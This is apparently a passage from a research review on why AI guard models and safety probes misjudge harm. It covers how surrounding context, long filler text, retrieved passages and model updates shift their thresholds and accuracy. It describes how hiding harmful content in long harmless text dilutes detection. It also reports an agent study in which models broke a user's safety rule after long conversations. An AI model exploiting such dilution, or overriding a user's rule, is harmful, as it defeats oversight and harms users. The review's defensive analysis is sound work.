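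The published counts fit this explanation. The paper describes the true category as a simple split at 0.5, which would put about 100 of the 999 test items in the rare category. But it reports 161, about the number expected if the labels were partly random. The reported precision and recall imply that the network assigned about 99 items to the rare category, roughly the number above 0.5.

Moving the boundary also wouldn't have made the network more accurate on this task. The probability of each category depended only on x, whatever the mix, so 0.5 was always the best place to divide them. But in the earlier example with two bell curves, the same score meant a lower chance of harm when harmful requests were rare. Albrecht and Spektor's general point, that models trained to minimise errors tend to favour the common category, applies to cases like that. Their network's results show no human-like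 contrast, but they don't establish a shift in the other direction either.

### Lists with different shares of harmful sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, measured how the mix of harmful and harmless text affects language models' judgements. They built numbered lists of sentences drawn at random from collections of social media posts and online comments, then asked a model to list the numbers of the harmful sentences. The share of harmful text was 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, or about 20 to 200 sentences at roughly 30 tokens each.

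The three models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all small and old by current standards. Separate datasets covered hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Each setting had 128 trials with different random sentences. The researchers also gave the models the same sentences one at a time to see how each model judged them without neighbours.

The models labelled many harmless sentences as harmful when judging them one at a time. In the hate speech dataset, 38% of the sentences were hateful, but Llama flagged 71%. It caught 89% of the hateful sentences, which implies that it also flagged about 60% of the others. We can use these two rates to calculate how often Llama would flag sentences in a list if the neighbouring sentences had no effect.

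| Harmful share of the list | Recall | Sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 61% | 7% |
| 10% | 89% | 63% | 14% |
| 25% | 89% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% | 75% | 60% |

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that precision rose with the share of harmful items, but the table shows that this would happen even if neighbouring items did not influence the verdicts.

Their other two results are better evidence. Recall rose with the harmful share, whereas a classifier that ignored the neighbours would have constant recall. The share of sentences the models flagged also came much closer to the true share than when they judged the sentences one at a time. In the table, by comparison, the flagged share changes only from 61% to 75% while the true share grows tenfold. Since the sentences were drawn at random, harmful sentences in the 50% lists were no more obvious on average than those in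 the 5% lists. So the models were more likely to flag a harmful sentence when more of its neighbours were harmful, which is assimilation.

The rise in recall could come from a lower threshold or from better discrimination. The false positive rate would distinguish the two, and the flagged share gives an indication of it. Let p be the harmful share and H the recall. If a model flags exactly as many sentences as are harmful, every missed harmful sentence is matched by one false alarm, so the false positive rate is

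F = p(1 − H) / (1 − p)

If the share of sentences flagged equals the share that are harmful, the false positive rate can't exceed 5.3% when 5% of the list is harmful. When half the list is harmful, the false positive rate equals the share of harmful sentences missed. Llama caught about 90% of hate speech when judging single sentences and less in lists, so its false positive rate would be at least 10%. The rate would therefore at least double as the harmful share rose. Recall also rose, and together these changes point to a lower threshold for flagging. Because the flagged share only approximated the true share, the calculation can show the likely direction of the change but not its exact size.

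Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives the model a better idea of how many sentences are harmful, but not of which ones. In a separate test they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. The number of sentences the model flagged still tracked the harmful share, but recall and precision both fell. The instructions can't explain this tracking, because the short example they contained, in which two of four sentences were toxic, was the same for every mix. A model might reach a plausible total by comparing each sentence with its neighbours, or by adjusting the length of its answer to the general tone of the list. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

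The paper's summary also reports that the models performed best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and the discussion suggests that the models have a built-in expectation of how common harm is. This claim is based on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, which changes with the share of harmful sentences even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. For a classifier that catches 60% of harmful sentences and flags 10% of harmless ones, macro-F1 is 64 when 5% of sentences are harmful, 76 at 25% and 74 at 50%. A peak near a quarter can therefore appear without any built-in expectation.

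For hate speech and offensive language, Llama had a slightly higher macro-F1 with lists than with single sentences when only 5% or 10% of the text was harmful, but it did better with single sentences at 25% and above. Llama tends to flag too much, which lowers its score most when little of the text is harmful. In those lists, the many harmless sentences seem to have reduced the over-flagging.

### Scores that move away from earlier items

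Language models showed contrast in another task, scoring documents for relevance to a search query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 several documents per prompt to test for threshold priming, an effect known from human assessors in which early documents set the standard for later ones. The models tended to give later documents lower scores if the earlier ones had been highly relevant, and higher scores if the earlier ones had been poor.

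Judging relevance may encourage this kind of comparison. A search engine has to put the best documents first, so a document's score naturally depends on what else is available. But an item's harmfulness under a written policy isn't supposed to depend on the other items. The result shows that language models can produce contrast within a batch, but we can't assume the same happens when they judge harm.

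### A large experiment with an unclear direction

The largest of these experiments is chutapp's *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), a 2026 project by Sid-Ali Temkit. The main dataset has 75,898 responses from 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. For comments, "yes" means the comment is harmless and "no" means the model would flag it.

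Temkit presented each test item alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier evaluations. About 90% of the earlier answers were "no" in one condition and "yes" in another, and a third condition had equal numbers of both. Each combination ran ten times. He then calculated a bias score:

B = P(r | history) − P(r | no history)

Here r is the most common answer in the history. A positive score means the model gave that answer more often than it did without a history, which is assimilation, and a negative score means it gave that answer less often.

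The project's summary describes the result as assimilation, but the reported scores don't support this description.

| Dominant answer in the history | Average bias score | Meaning according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | −0.107 | "No" became less common, so "yes" became more common |
| "Yes" | +0.049 | "Yes" became more common |

If the scores are correct as reported, models answered "yes" more often after a run of either answer, but the increase was larger after a run of "no", and that difference would be contrast. If the negative sign in the first row is a mistake, models answered "no" more often after a run of "no" and "yes" more often after a run of "yes", which would be assimilation.

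Some details support the literal reading. The five largest shifts reported for ambiguous comments came from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. One of the comments called an idea the dumbest its writer had ever heard. The model judged it inappropriate in all ten runs without a history, and appropriate in all ten after a history of mostly rejections. In a separate test on code, the same model's probability of starting an answer with "yes" rose after both kinds of history. But these examples come from one model, and the five comments are extreme cases. A later version of the analysis adds a twelfth model and still combines negative scores with a claim of assimilation. The overall direction is still unknown, but the raw answers are public, so a recalculation could settle it.

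Another analysis has the same problem. The average score was +0.051 when the dominant answer in the history was correct for the test item, and −0.110 when it was wrong. By the formula, the correct answer became more common in both cases. The histories contained accurate evaluations, so they may have taught the models what Temkit meant by terms such as "ready for use". But he coded "yes" as the correct answer for every ambiguous item, so a general increase in "yes" answers would produce much of the same pattern.

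The shift was about the same size after five earlier evaluations as after fifty, and in a test on two small models, five one-sided evaluations had the same effect wherever they appeared among 45 balanced ones. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian formula for demonstrations, in which every example adds evidence. The average score was −0.030 for comments, a shift of about three percentage points, and −0.106 for code. The difference may be partly because "ready for use" is a vaguer standard than "appropriate".

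AMEL has three other limitations. First, balanced histories also shifted the verdicts, with an average score of −0.097, almost as far from zero as the score after mostly "no" answers. Earlier evaluations of any kind seem to have an effect of their own, as the neutral opening question did in Jordan's study of refusals. Temkit did not include a history without evaluations, so the results don't show whether any earlier text would do the same. The effect of one-sided histories should therefore be measured against balanced histories, not an empty conversation.

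Second, ten runs per condition give noisy results for uncertain items. If a model has a 50% chance of answering "yes", two sets of ten runs differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when nothing has changed. If it always gives the same answer, they don't differ at all. Part of the reported correlation between a model's uncertainty and the absolute size of the shift (0.47) must come from this noise. The average of the signed scores is better evidence, because random differences in opposite directions cancel out. It was −0.127 for the most uncertain items and −0.041 for those on which all the runs without a history agreed. Uncertain items therefore probably do shift more, as expected near a threshold.

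Third, one test was meant to show that models bias themselves through their own earlier answers. Three small models each judged 21 items in one conversation, with the good items first, the ambiguous ones next and the bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item, but a model that judged every item independently would also reject more of them towards the end. When good and bad items alternated, there was no significant drift.

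### The direction depends on the task

The experiments differ in what the judge knew and had to do, and these differences may explain part of the disagreement.

| Judge and task | Evidence available during the task | Shift of the next verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People judging dots, faces and proposals (Levari and colleagues) | Earlier items, no feedback | Contrast |
| People searching images for rare targets | Earlier items, often with feedback | Assimilation |
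| LSTM sorting numbers (Albrecht and Spektor) | Earlier inputs, no feedback in the test | Can't tell, possibly none |
| LLMs listing harmful sentences (Ghorbanpour and Fraser) | The whole list at once | Assimilation |
| LLMs scoring relevance in batches | Other documents in the batch | Contrast |
| LLMs answering yes or no after earlier evaluations (Temkit) | Earlier items with accurate answers | Can't tell |

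Assimilation appears when the judge can learn or estimate how common the target is, and contrast appears when the judge mainly has other items to compare with. This pattern fits the effect of feedback on people, but for language models it is only a hypothesis, because it rests on two experiments with different models, questions and answer formats. A direct test would give one model the same borderline requests after mostly harmful, mostly harmless and balanced runs, once with correct labels on the earlier items and once without labels. If the hypothesis is right, the model's judgements should shift towards assimilation with labels and towards contrast without them.

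## Does harmless extra text in the prompt change the verdict?

The requests and verdicts that precede an item may give some information about it. Adding an encyclopaedia passage about household chemicals should not change the verdict on the drain-cleaner question, because the passage doesn't indicate why someone is asking. This reasoning doesn't apply when a request becomes harmful only once the model combines separate parts of a long context, because the context then changes what the user is asking for. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examines such requests.

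### Wikipedia passages next to a harmful request

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. She et al. tested how guard models handle these longer prompts. They combined each of 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks with the five English Wikipedia passages that best matched it. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, plus two general models prompted to act as guards, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

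Flip rates ranged from 3% to 24% and averaged about 11%. Because 72% of the flips were new errors, the share of harmful requests the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that rise. It changed 24% of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them for the worse, so its miss rate rose by roughly 19 points.

The paper reports no reruns of unchanged prompts, but random variation between runs should flip verdicts about equally often in each direction, so it can't explain the higher miss rate.

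She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, most of which sound harmful. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only 33% of these flips were new errors, from "safe" to "unsafe". So roughly seven in ten flips went towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless requests. This looks mainly like a raised threshold for judging a request unsafe. It is also assimilation, because the verdicts moved towards the harmless surrounding text. A raised threshold can't explain the other flips, which went towards "unsafe". She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informational prose with safe content, or default to "safe" when a complicated input leaves them uncertain.

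The team tested how the guards judge responses by keeping each response fixed and adding the passages only to the user's request. Across 54,179 responses from eight chat models, 5% to 15% of the verdicts flipped, 8.4% on average. The team labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% were new errors.

The paper takes this as a sign that guards miss harmful responses they had previously caught. But the team also labelled 50 flips on responses to harmless requests, and of all 200 flips, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". The passages evidently caused errors in both directions, which suggests that the guards got worse at telling safe responses from unsafe ones, more than that their threshold for "unsafe" moved. The sample is small, with 30 flips per guard on responses to harmful requests, and the share of these that were new errors ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama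 Guard 4.

A guard may be stable in one role and unstable in the other. GPT-OSS-20B was the second most stable at judging requests but the least stable at judging responses.

### The number and relevance of the passages

One passage caused most of the flips. When GPT-OSS-20B checked responses, its flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' rates rose by at most 1.5 points. When the guards checked requests, only Llama Guard 4's flip rate clearly changed with the number of passages. She et al. conclude that the length of the context is unlikely to be the main cause of the flips.

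However, the flip rate counts corrections as well as new errors, and the share of new errors grew with more passages. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful requests were new errors, so 100 flips would add a net total of about 10 missed requests. With ten passages, 95% were new errors, and 100 flips would add about 90. Most of the increase in missed requests for this guard came from the passages after the first. Llama Guard 3's share of new errors rose less, from 50% to 75%.

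Some of the flips seen with the first passage may come from the instruction that accompanied it. The prompt told the model to answer the question from its own knowledge and the documents, which presents a harmful request as an ordinary question-answering task. The team never tested this instruction without any passages, so its effect can't be separated from that of the first passage.

The relevance of the passages had a modest effect that differed by model. When random passages replaced the matching ones, Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-OSS models flipped fewer verdicts on requests, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more and Llama Guard 2 slightly more. On responses, random passages lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guard except GPT-OSS-120B. A different search method produced fewer flips, but the pattern across guards was similar.

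### Two remedies with small effects

She and colleagues also tried raising the guard's reasoning effort. They could test this only on GPT-OSS-120B, because the smaller model used up its token limit before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. High reasoning effort lowered the flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on responses. On requests, new errors also made up a smaller share of the flips, but the guard still missed more harmful requests when the prompt included passages than when it didn't.

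They also rewrote the guards' instructions to say that the message might contain retrieved passages, which the guard should ignore. The flip rate fell for three of the five guards on requests and for all five on responses. But new errors made up a larger share of the flips on requests for four of the five, so a lower flip rate didn't necessarily mean fewer missed requests. The instruction apparently wasn't enough to make the guards disregard the passages.

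### Longer texts and newer guards

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested newer guards on much longer inputs. They took short harmful and harmless samples from 17 benchmarks and hid each one in Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 models in 15 configurations, because the two Qwen3Guard models each ran in both strict and loose mode.

On average, the guards caught 73% of the harmful samples at 256 words and 23% at 32,768 words. The share of harmless samples they passed fell by only 1.3 points, but this average combines two opposite changes. The share fell for four models that sometimes produced output the researchers couldn't read as a verdict and counted as an error. WildGuard did this for 40% of the longest texts. In the other 11 configurations the share rose, as false alarms fell by about 8 points.

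Chen and colleagues report both error rates, so we can calculate d′ and c from their results. The table compares the shortest texts with the longest.

| Guard model | Harm caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% → 69% | 19% → 20% | 1.87 → 1.33 | −0.05 → 0.17 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% → 50% | 33% → 22% | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88% → 45% | 19% → 11% | 2.09 → 1.09 | −0.15 → 0.69 |
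| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 88% → 33% | 15% → 5% | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83% → 32% | 11% → 5% | 2.20 → 1.15 | 0.15 → 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% → 15% | 8% → 2% | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 |

In all six models the threshold rose and discrimination fell. If Qwen3Guard's threshold had risen enough to reduce its false alarms to 5% but its discrimination had not changed, it would have caught about 70% of the harmful samples instead of 33%. Lowering the threshold for long texts would therefore recover only part of the loss.

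The result holds for filler other than Wikipedia text. When the filler was real chat conversations, program code or Chinese text, six of the guards lost between 33 and 41 points of recall over the same range of lengths.

### Dilution of attention

A language model combines information from different tokens through attention, which gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the harmful passage has n tokens, the filler has m, and each harmful token gets r times the weight of a filler token. The harmful passage's share of the attention is then

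share = nr / (nr + m)

With 50 harmful tokens and r = 20, the harmful tokens' share falls from 83% with 200 filler tokens to 2.4% with 40,000. On the dilution explanation, this is why the same harmful passage contributes less to the verdict in a longer prompt.

Chen and colleagues measured these shares in six guards, at the point where the guard produces its verdict. As the text grew 128-fold, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. This drop is much smaller than in the example, probably because the guard's instructions and other fixed parts of the prompt also receive a large share at every length. The gap between the guard's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank as the text grew.

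To separate dilution from length, the team also filled long texts with copies of the harmful sample. Recall fell from 85% to 68% with these copies, and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Length alone therefore seems to explain about 18 of the 51 percentage points lost with harmless filler. It could explain more, because a hundred copies give the guard a hundred chances to detect the harm.

In another test, the team let the guards attend only to the harmful passage within the long text, and recall rose from 48% to 70%. Some of those flags may not reflect recognised harm, because the guards still flagged 24% of the texts when they could attend only to an equal amount of filler. Directly increasing attention to the harmful passage in a small part of the model raised recall by up to 6.4 points.

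Dilution doesn't fully explain these results. Guards caught more harm at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle, even though the formula gives the same share wherever the harmful passage is. For requests in texts of about 16,000 words, the difference was 31 points.

The filler's topic also mattered. Chen and colleagues' guards caught 2 to 4 points more harm when the filler was related to the harmful sample, perhaps because related text keeps the risky subject prominent. She and colleagues mostly found fewer flips with random passages, but the two studies agree on some models. The one exception among Chen and colleagues' guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, did better with random text, as did both GPT-OSS models in She and colleagues' study. Llama Guard 4 did better with related text in both studies when it checked requests. Only Llama Guard 3 had clearly opposite results in the two studies.

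### Inputs unlike the training examples

Developers train most guards on short texts, so a long input is unfamiliar to them, and its harmless text also dilutes the harm. Splitting the input addresses both problems. When Chen and colleagues cut the longest texts into pieces of 256 words and flagged a text if the guard flagged any piece, the average F1 of six guards rose from 40 to 78. The guards could evidently still detect the harm, but this result doesn't show whether they had missed it because of the unfamiliar length or the dilution. The test also favoured splitting, because the team had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guards flagged. With ordinary text, 128 pieces with a 1% false alarm rate each would give a 72% chance of at least one false alarm.

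An experiment in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) separates the explanations better. kNNGuard has no training phase. It stores 50 allowed and 50 prohibited example prompts, finds those whose activations most resemble a new prompt's, and decides the verdict by a vote among their labels. Changing the examples therefore changes what the guard compares new prompts with, without altering the language model.

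The table shows the average AUC on harmful content for two language models with about 4 billion parameters, using activations alone.

| Stored examples | Prompts tested | Where the guard reads activations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Up to 256 tokens | Last token | 0.74 |
| Short | Over 1,000 tokens | Last token | 0.55 |
| Long | Over 1,000 tokens | Last token | 0.72 |
| Long | Over 1,000 tokens | Every 256th token | 0.83 |

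With short examples, the guard was only slightly better than chance on long prompts. Longer examples restored most of the lost performance even though the tested prompts still contained as much harmless text, so unfamiliar length was the main cause here. Reading activations at several places in the text and averaging the two highest scores improved performance further, as we would expect if a single reading at the end loses information from earlier in the text.

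In these prompts, however, harmful material tended to run through the whole text, and a simpler classifier that read only the first 256 tokens reached an AUC of about 0.78. Dilution therefore had less opportunity to affect the verdict than in Chen and colleagues' test, which hid a harmful sentence in Wikipedia text. The two results are compatible, and which cause has the larger effect probably depends on how much of the text is harmful.

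### Retrieved documents and chat models

Retrieved documents can affect the chat model as well as its guard. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of harmful requests without documents and 7.9% with documents that had been judged safe. Even a single document could change the behaviour.

A document can be safe in itself and still help answer a harmful question, so in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents' contents. They gave five open chat models 346 harmful questions in four conditions and counted how many each model answered correctly.

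| Documents in the prompt | Harmful questions answered correctly (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 26% |
| Random harmless articles | 0.3% to 3% |
| Articles on the topic, without the answer | 4% to 19% |
| Articles including the answer | 41% to 91% |

Three guard models also voted on whether each response was unsafe. Random articles gave the safest results overall, so extra text alone doesn't make these models answer harmful questions. Articles that covered the question's topic but didn't contain the answer raised the share of unsafe responses for Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly for Phi-4, while the share for the other three models stayed near or below its usual level.

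A model given articles about birds and trees may decline a question about explosives because the articles don't contain the answer, so the low figures for random articles don't show that the models became better at recognising harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should count inability to answer separately from unwillingness to help.

### Agents with padded contexts

With AI agents, it is also hard to tell whether a model can't do a task or won't. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models simulated harmful tasks and matching harmless ones from the AgentHarm benchmark. They used its easiest version, which includes detailed instructions, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

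| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The paper is inconsistent about Grok 4 Fast's final refusal rate. The abstract gives about 10%, but the results section gives half the original rate, which would be about 40%.

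In either case, fewer refusals didn't mean that Grok 4 Fast completed more harmful tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and it often neither refused nor did the work. GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals are equally ambiguous, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. A few refusals came only after the agent had used a tool.

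The type and position of the padding affected how much of the harmful task an agent completed. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with unrelated fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and finally a list of other tasks, some of them harmful. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order. Both models' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the agent began to act. These comparisons measured task completion, so they don't show how the type or position of padding affects refusal.

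Hadeliya and colleagues accessed the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters. If a filter blocked a prompt because the input was strange, that would look like a refusal by the model. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, labelled the refusals for three of the four agents. The tested models are also at least a generation old.

Loss of general ability clearly explains part of these results, since models also did worse on the harmless tasks. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report by the database company Chroma, likewise found that models do worse on deliberately simple tasks as the input grows.

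Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents follow a user's safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, when the user asks them to resume a task after a long and entirely harmless conversation. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases when the rule appeared only early in the conversation. When the user restated the rule with the task, the rate was 1.0%, the same as after a short conversation, and GPT-5.5 completed 89% of the tasks safely. The long conversation had therefore weakened the effect of the earlier rule without noticeably reducing the model's ability to do the task or follow the rule.

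The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did lose ability. Even with the rule restated, its rate of safe completion fell from 30% after a short conversation to 13% after a long one. The comparison would also work for refusals, though following a user's rule isn't the same as judging whether a request is harmful. Researchers could place the same harmful request before or after the padding, and give the agent a harmless task of equal difficulty in the same positions.

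## What happens when requests differ from the training data?

A developer usually sets a classifier's threshold before launch, using the data available then. If later requests score higher or lower overall than that data did, the error rates change, even if harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. The classifier can also be worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones in new data, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

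In the worked example, the classifier's scores follow N(0,1) for harmless requests and N(2,1) for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and 37% of harmful ones. If every score rises by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15% of harmless requests and 83% of harmful ones. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the order of the scores doesn't change.

### A frozen threshold under an updated model

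Shire and Kim (2026) found almost exactly these numbers in a real probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examines what happens if a company replaces a language model but keeps the probe trained on it. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they applied the unchanged probe and threshold to the activations of the model's successor. The test prompts stayed the same, but the activations no longer resembled those the probe had learned from.

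The table shows five of the 18 tests. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Update | False alarms, new rate ÷ old rate | Harm caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to fine-tuned model | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
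| Tulu 3 8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) If one request in a hundred is harmful, this probe's precision falls from 28% to 5%. In the last row, the opposite happened, and the probe missed far more harmful requests than before.

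False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator who monitored only the AUC would have missed these changes. Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought false alarms back to the target in the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report the result, which suggests that the failure is easy to repair once someone detects it.

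The false alarm rate got worse mostly because the scores of harmless requests shifted and spread out. In the second half of the study, the change in the mean and spread of these scores accounted for the new false alarm rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 57 of 63 comparisons across several layers. The change in the mean alone accounted for it in fewer comparisons.

Additional safety training can also disturb a safety probe. After 25 steps of fine-tuning Mistral 7B on general instructions, the probe's false alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times its target. Safety training presumably changes how the model represents harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

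Large shifts were more common when a base model became a chat model than when developers updated an existing chat model. But the two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. All the models are small and public, and Shire and Kim don't claim that any company has kept a probe frozen in this way.

### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

Probes also fail on prompts from new datasets, and a moved threshold doesn't fully explain these failures. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe to separate one set of harmful prompts from the harmless instructions in Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two sets. But they classified only 0% to 43% of prompts as harmful in HarmBench and AdvBench, two harmful sets they weren't trained on. They still correctly classified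 79% to 95% of the instructions in Dolly, a new harmless set.

Comparing these test sets helps to distinguish a moved threshold from poorer discrimination, even though each set is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. In nine of the 14 combinations of language model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly instructions than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. A higher threshold would lower both shares but wouldn't normally reverse their order, so these probes had probably also become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

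The probes seem to have relied on how the prompts were phrased. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about bombs into one about bread, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar data. This shortcut was easy to learn because the harmful training prompts came from one source and the harmless ones from another, so any difference in style between the sources also separated the labels.

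More varied training data may help. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that hadn't trained on HarmBench had an AUC of 0.81 on it. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same language model caught only 8% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on the training data. An AUC of 0.81 is well above chance, but it can't be compared directly with those detection rates, because a probe with that AUC can still miss most harmful requests if its threshold is badly placed. Probes still do better on familiar data. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which the AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training.

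David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, also improved a probe by adding a short instruction after the user's request. The instruction asked the model to classify the request, and the probe read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so most of the benefit came from asking the model to classify, not from naming the criterion. Other additions were less reliable. Telling the model to read the message carefully raised Llama's AUC on some datasets but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.63 on another.

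### Other domains and other policies

The definition of harm can also differ from the one a classifier was trained on. Kang and colleagues built their benchmark from more than 150 published policies, including platform rules, company codes of conduct and the EU's AI Act, across eight domains. Language models wrote examples that broke a particular rule, then rewrote each one as a safe example on the same topic. In 2025, the team tested 19 guard models on these examples.

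They published F1 and recall for each domain. Because the benchmark has about as many safe examples as unsafe ones, the false alarm rate F follows from these two figures and the share of harm caught, H:

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)

The table gives the share of harmful examples caught, followed by the approximate share of harmless ones flagged.

| Guard model | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
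|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% / 4% | 74% / 11% | 84% / 27% | 55% / 17% | 90% / 22% |
| WildGuard | 77% / 1% | 64% / 3% | 65% / 23% | 50% / 33% | 86% / 29% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% / 47% | 66% / 67% | 23% / 15% | 29% / 20% | 76% / 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% / 46% | 47% / 48% | 44% / 47% | 52% / 56% | 53% / 52% |

Llama Guard 4 separated harmful from harmless examples well in cybersecurity but not at all in law, where it flagged about two thirds of both. Adjusting its threshold is unlikely to fix that. WildGuard also caught less harm in law than in cybersecurity, but its false alarm rate fell from about 29% to 3%. Raising its threshold would have had much the same effect.

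Llama Guard 3 1B performed at about chance level in every domain. Kang and colleagues take its higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423) as evidence that smaller guards can match or beat larger ones. However, on a balanced test, random guessing has an F1 of about 0.5, and flagging every request has an F1 of 0.67. The larger version caught about 70% of harmful cybersecurity requests with roughly 1% false alarms, so it could clearly tell harmful requests from harmless ones in at least one domain.

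Results also varied within domains. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Hate speech is an older and more familiar category in safety datasets, and Kang and colleagues suggest that developers have given some other risks too little attention.

Newer versions of a guard covered more of these categories, but not all. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, and the average over 23 Instagram categories roughly doubled. F1 on hate speech fell slightly from version 3 to version 4. The drop was much larger on examples based on the EU's data protection law, where Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations and Llama Guard 4 caught only 3%.

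Some of these misses may be correct under the guard's own policy, because a developer who wants to block violence and fraud may never have meant the guard to detect breaches of data protection law. An employer who installs it to prevent such breaches would still be unprotected. The 19 models predate guards that can read a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, so the figures don't show how well a guard can apply an unfamiliar policy when given its text.

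### Choosing a model on familiar data

Developers usually compare several versions of a classifier before release and keep the one with the best score. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found that this could have led them to choose the wrong version. Baszta, a Polish guard model from the company Billennium, detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its 26,248 training texts are mostly statements, many of them from social media. The main test on new data uses Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful prompts, most of them phrased as commands.

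An early version of the model still ranked many of the new prompts correctly but gave them much lower scores. For self-harm, the average predicted probability on harmful texts fell from 0.81 on familiar data to 0.27 on Gadzi Język, where the AUC was still 0.94. For sexual content, it fell from 0.78 to 0.21, with an AUC of 0.93. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss many harmful prompts that the model ranked correctly.

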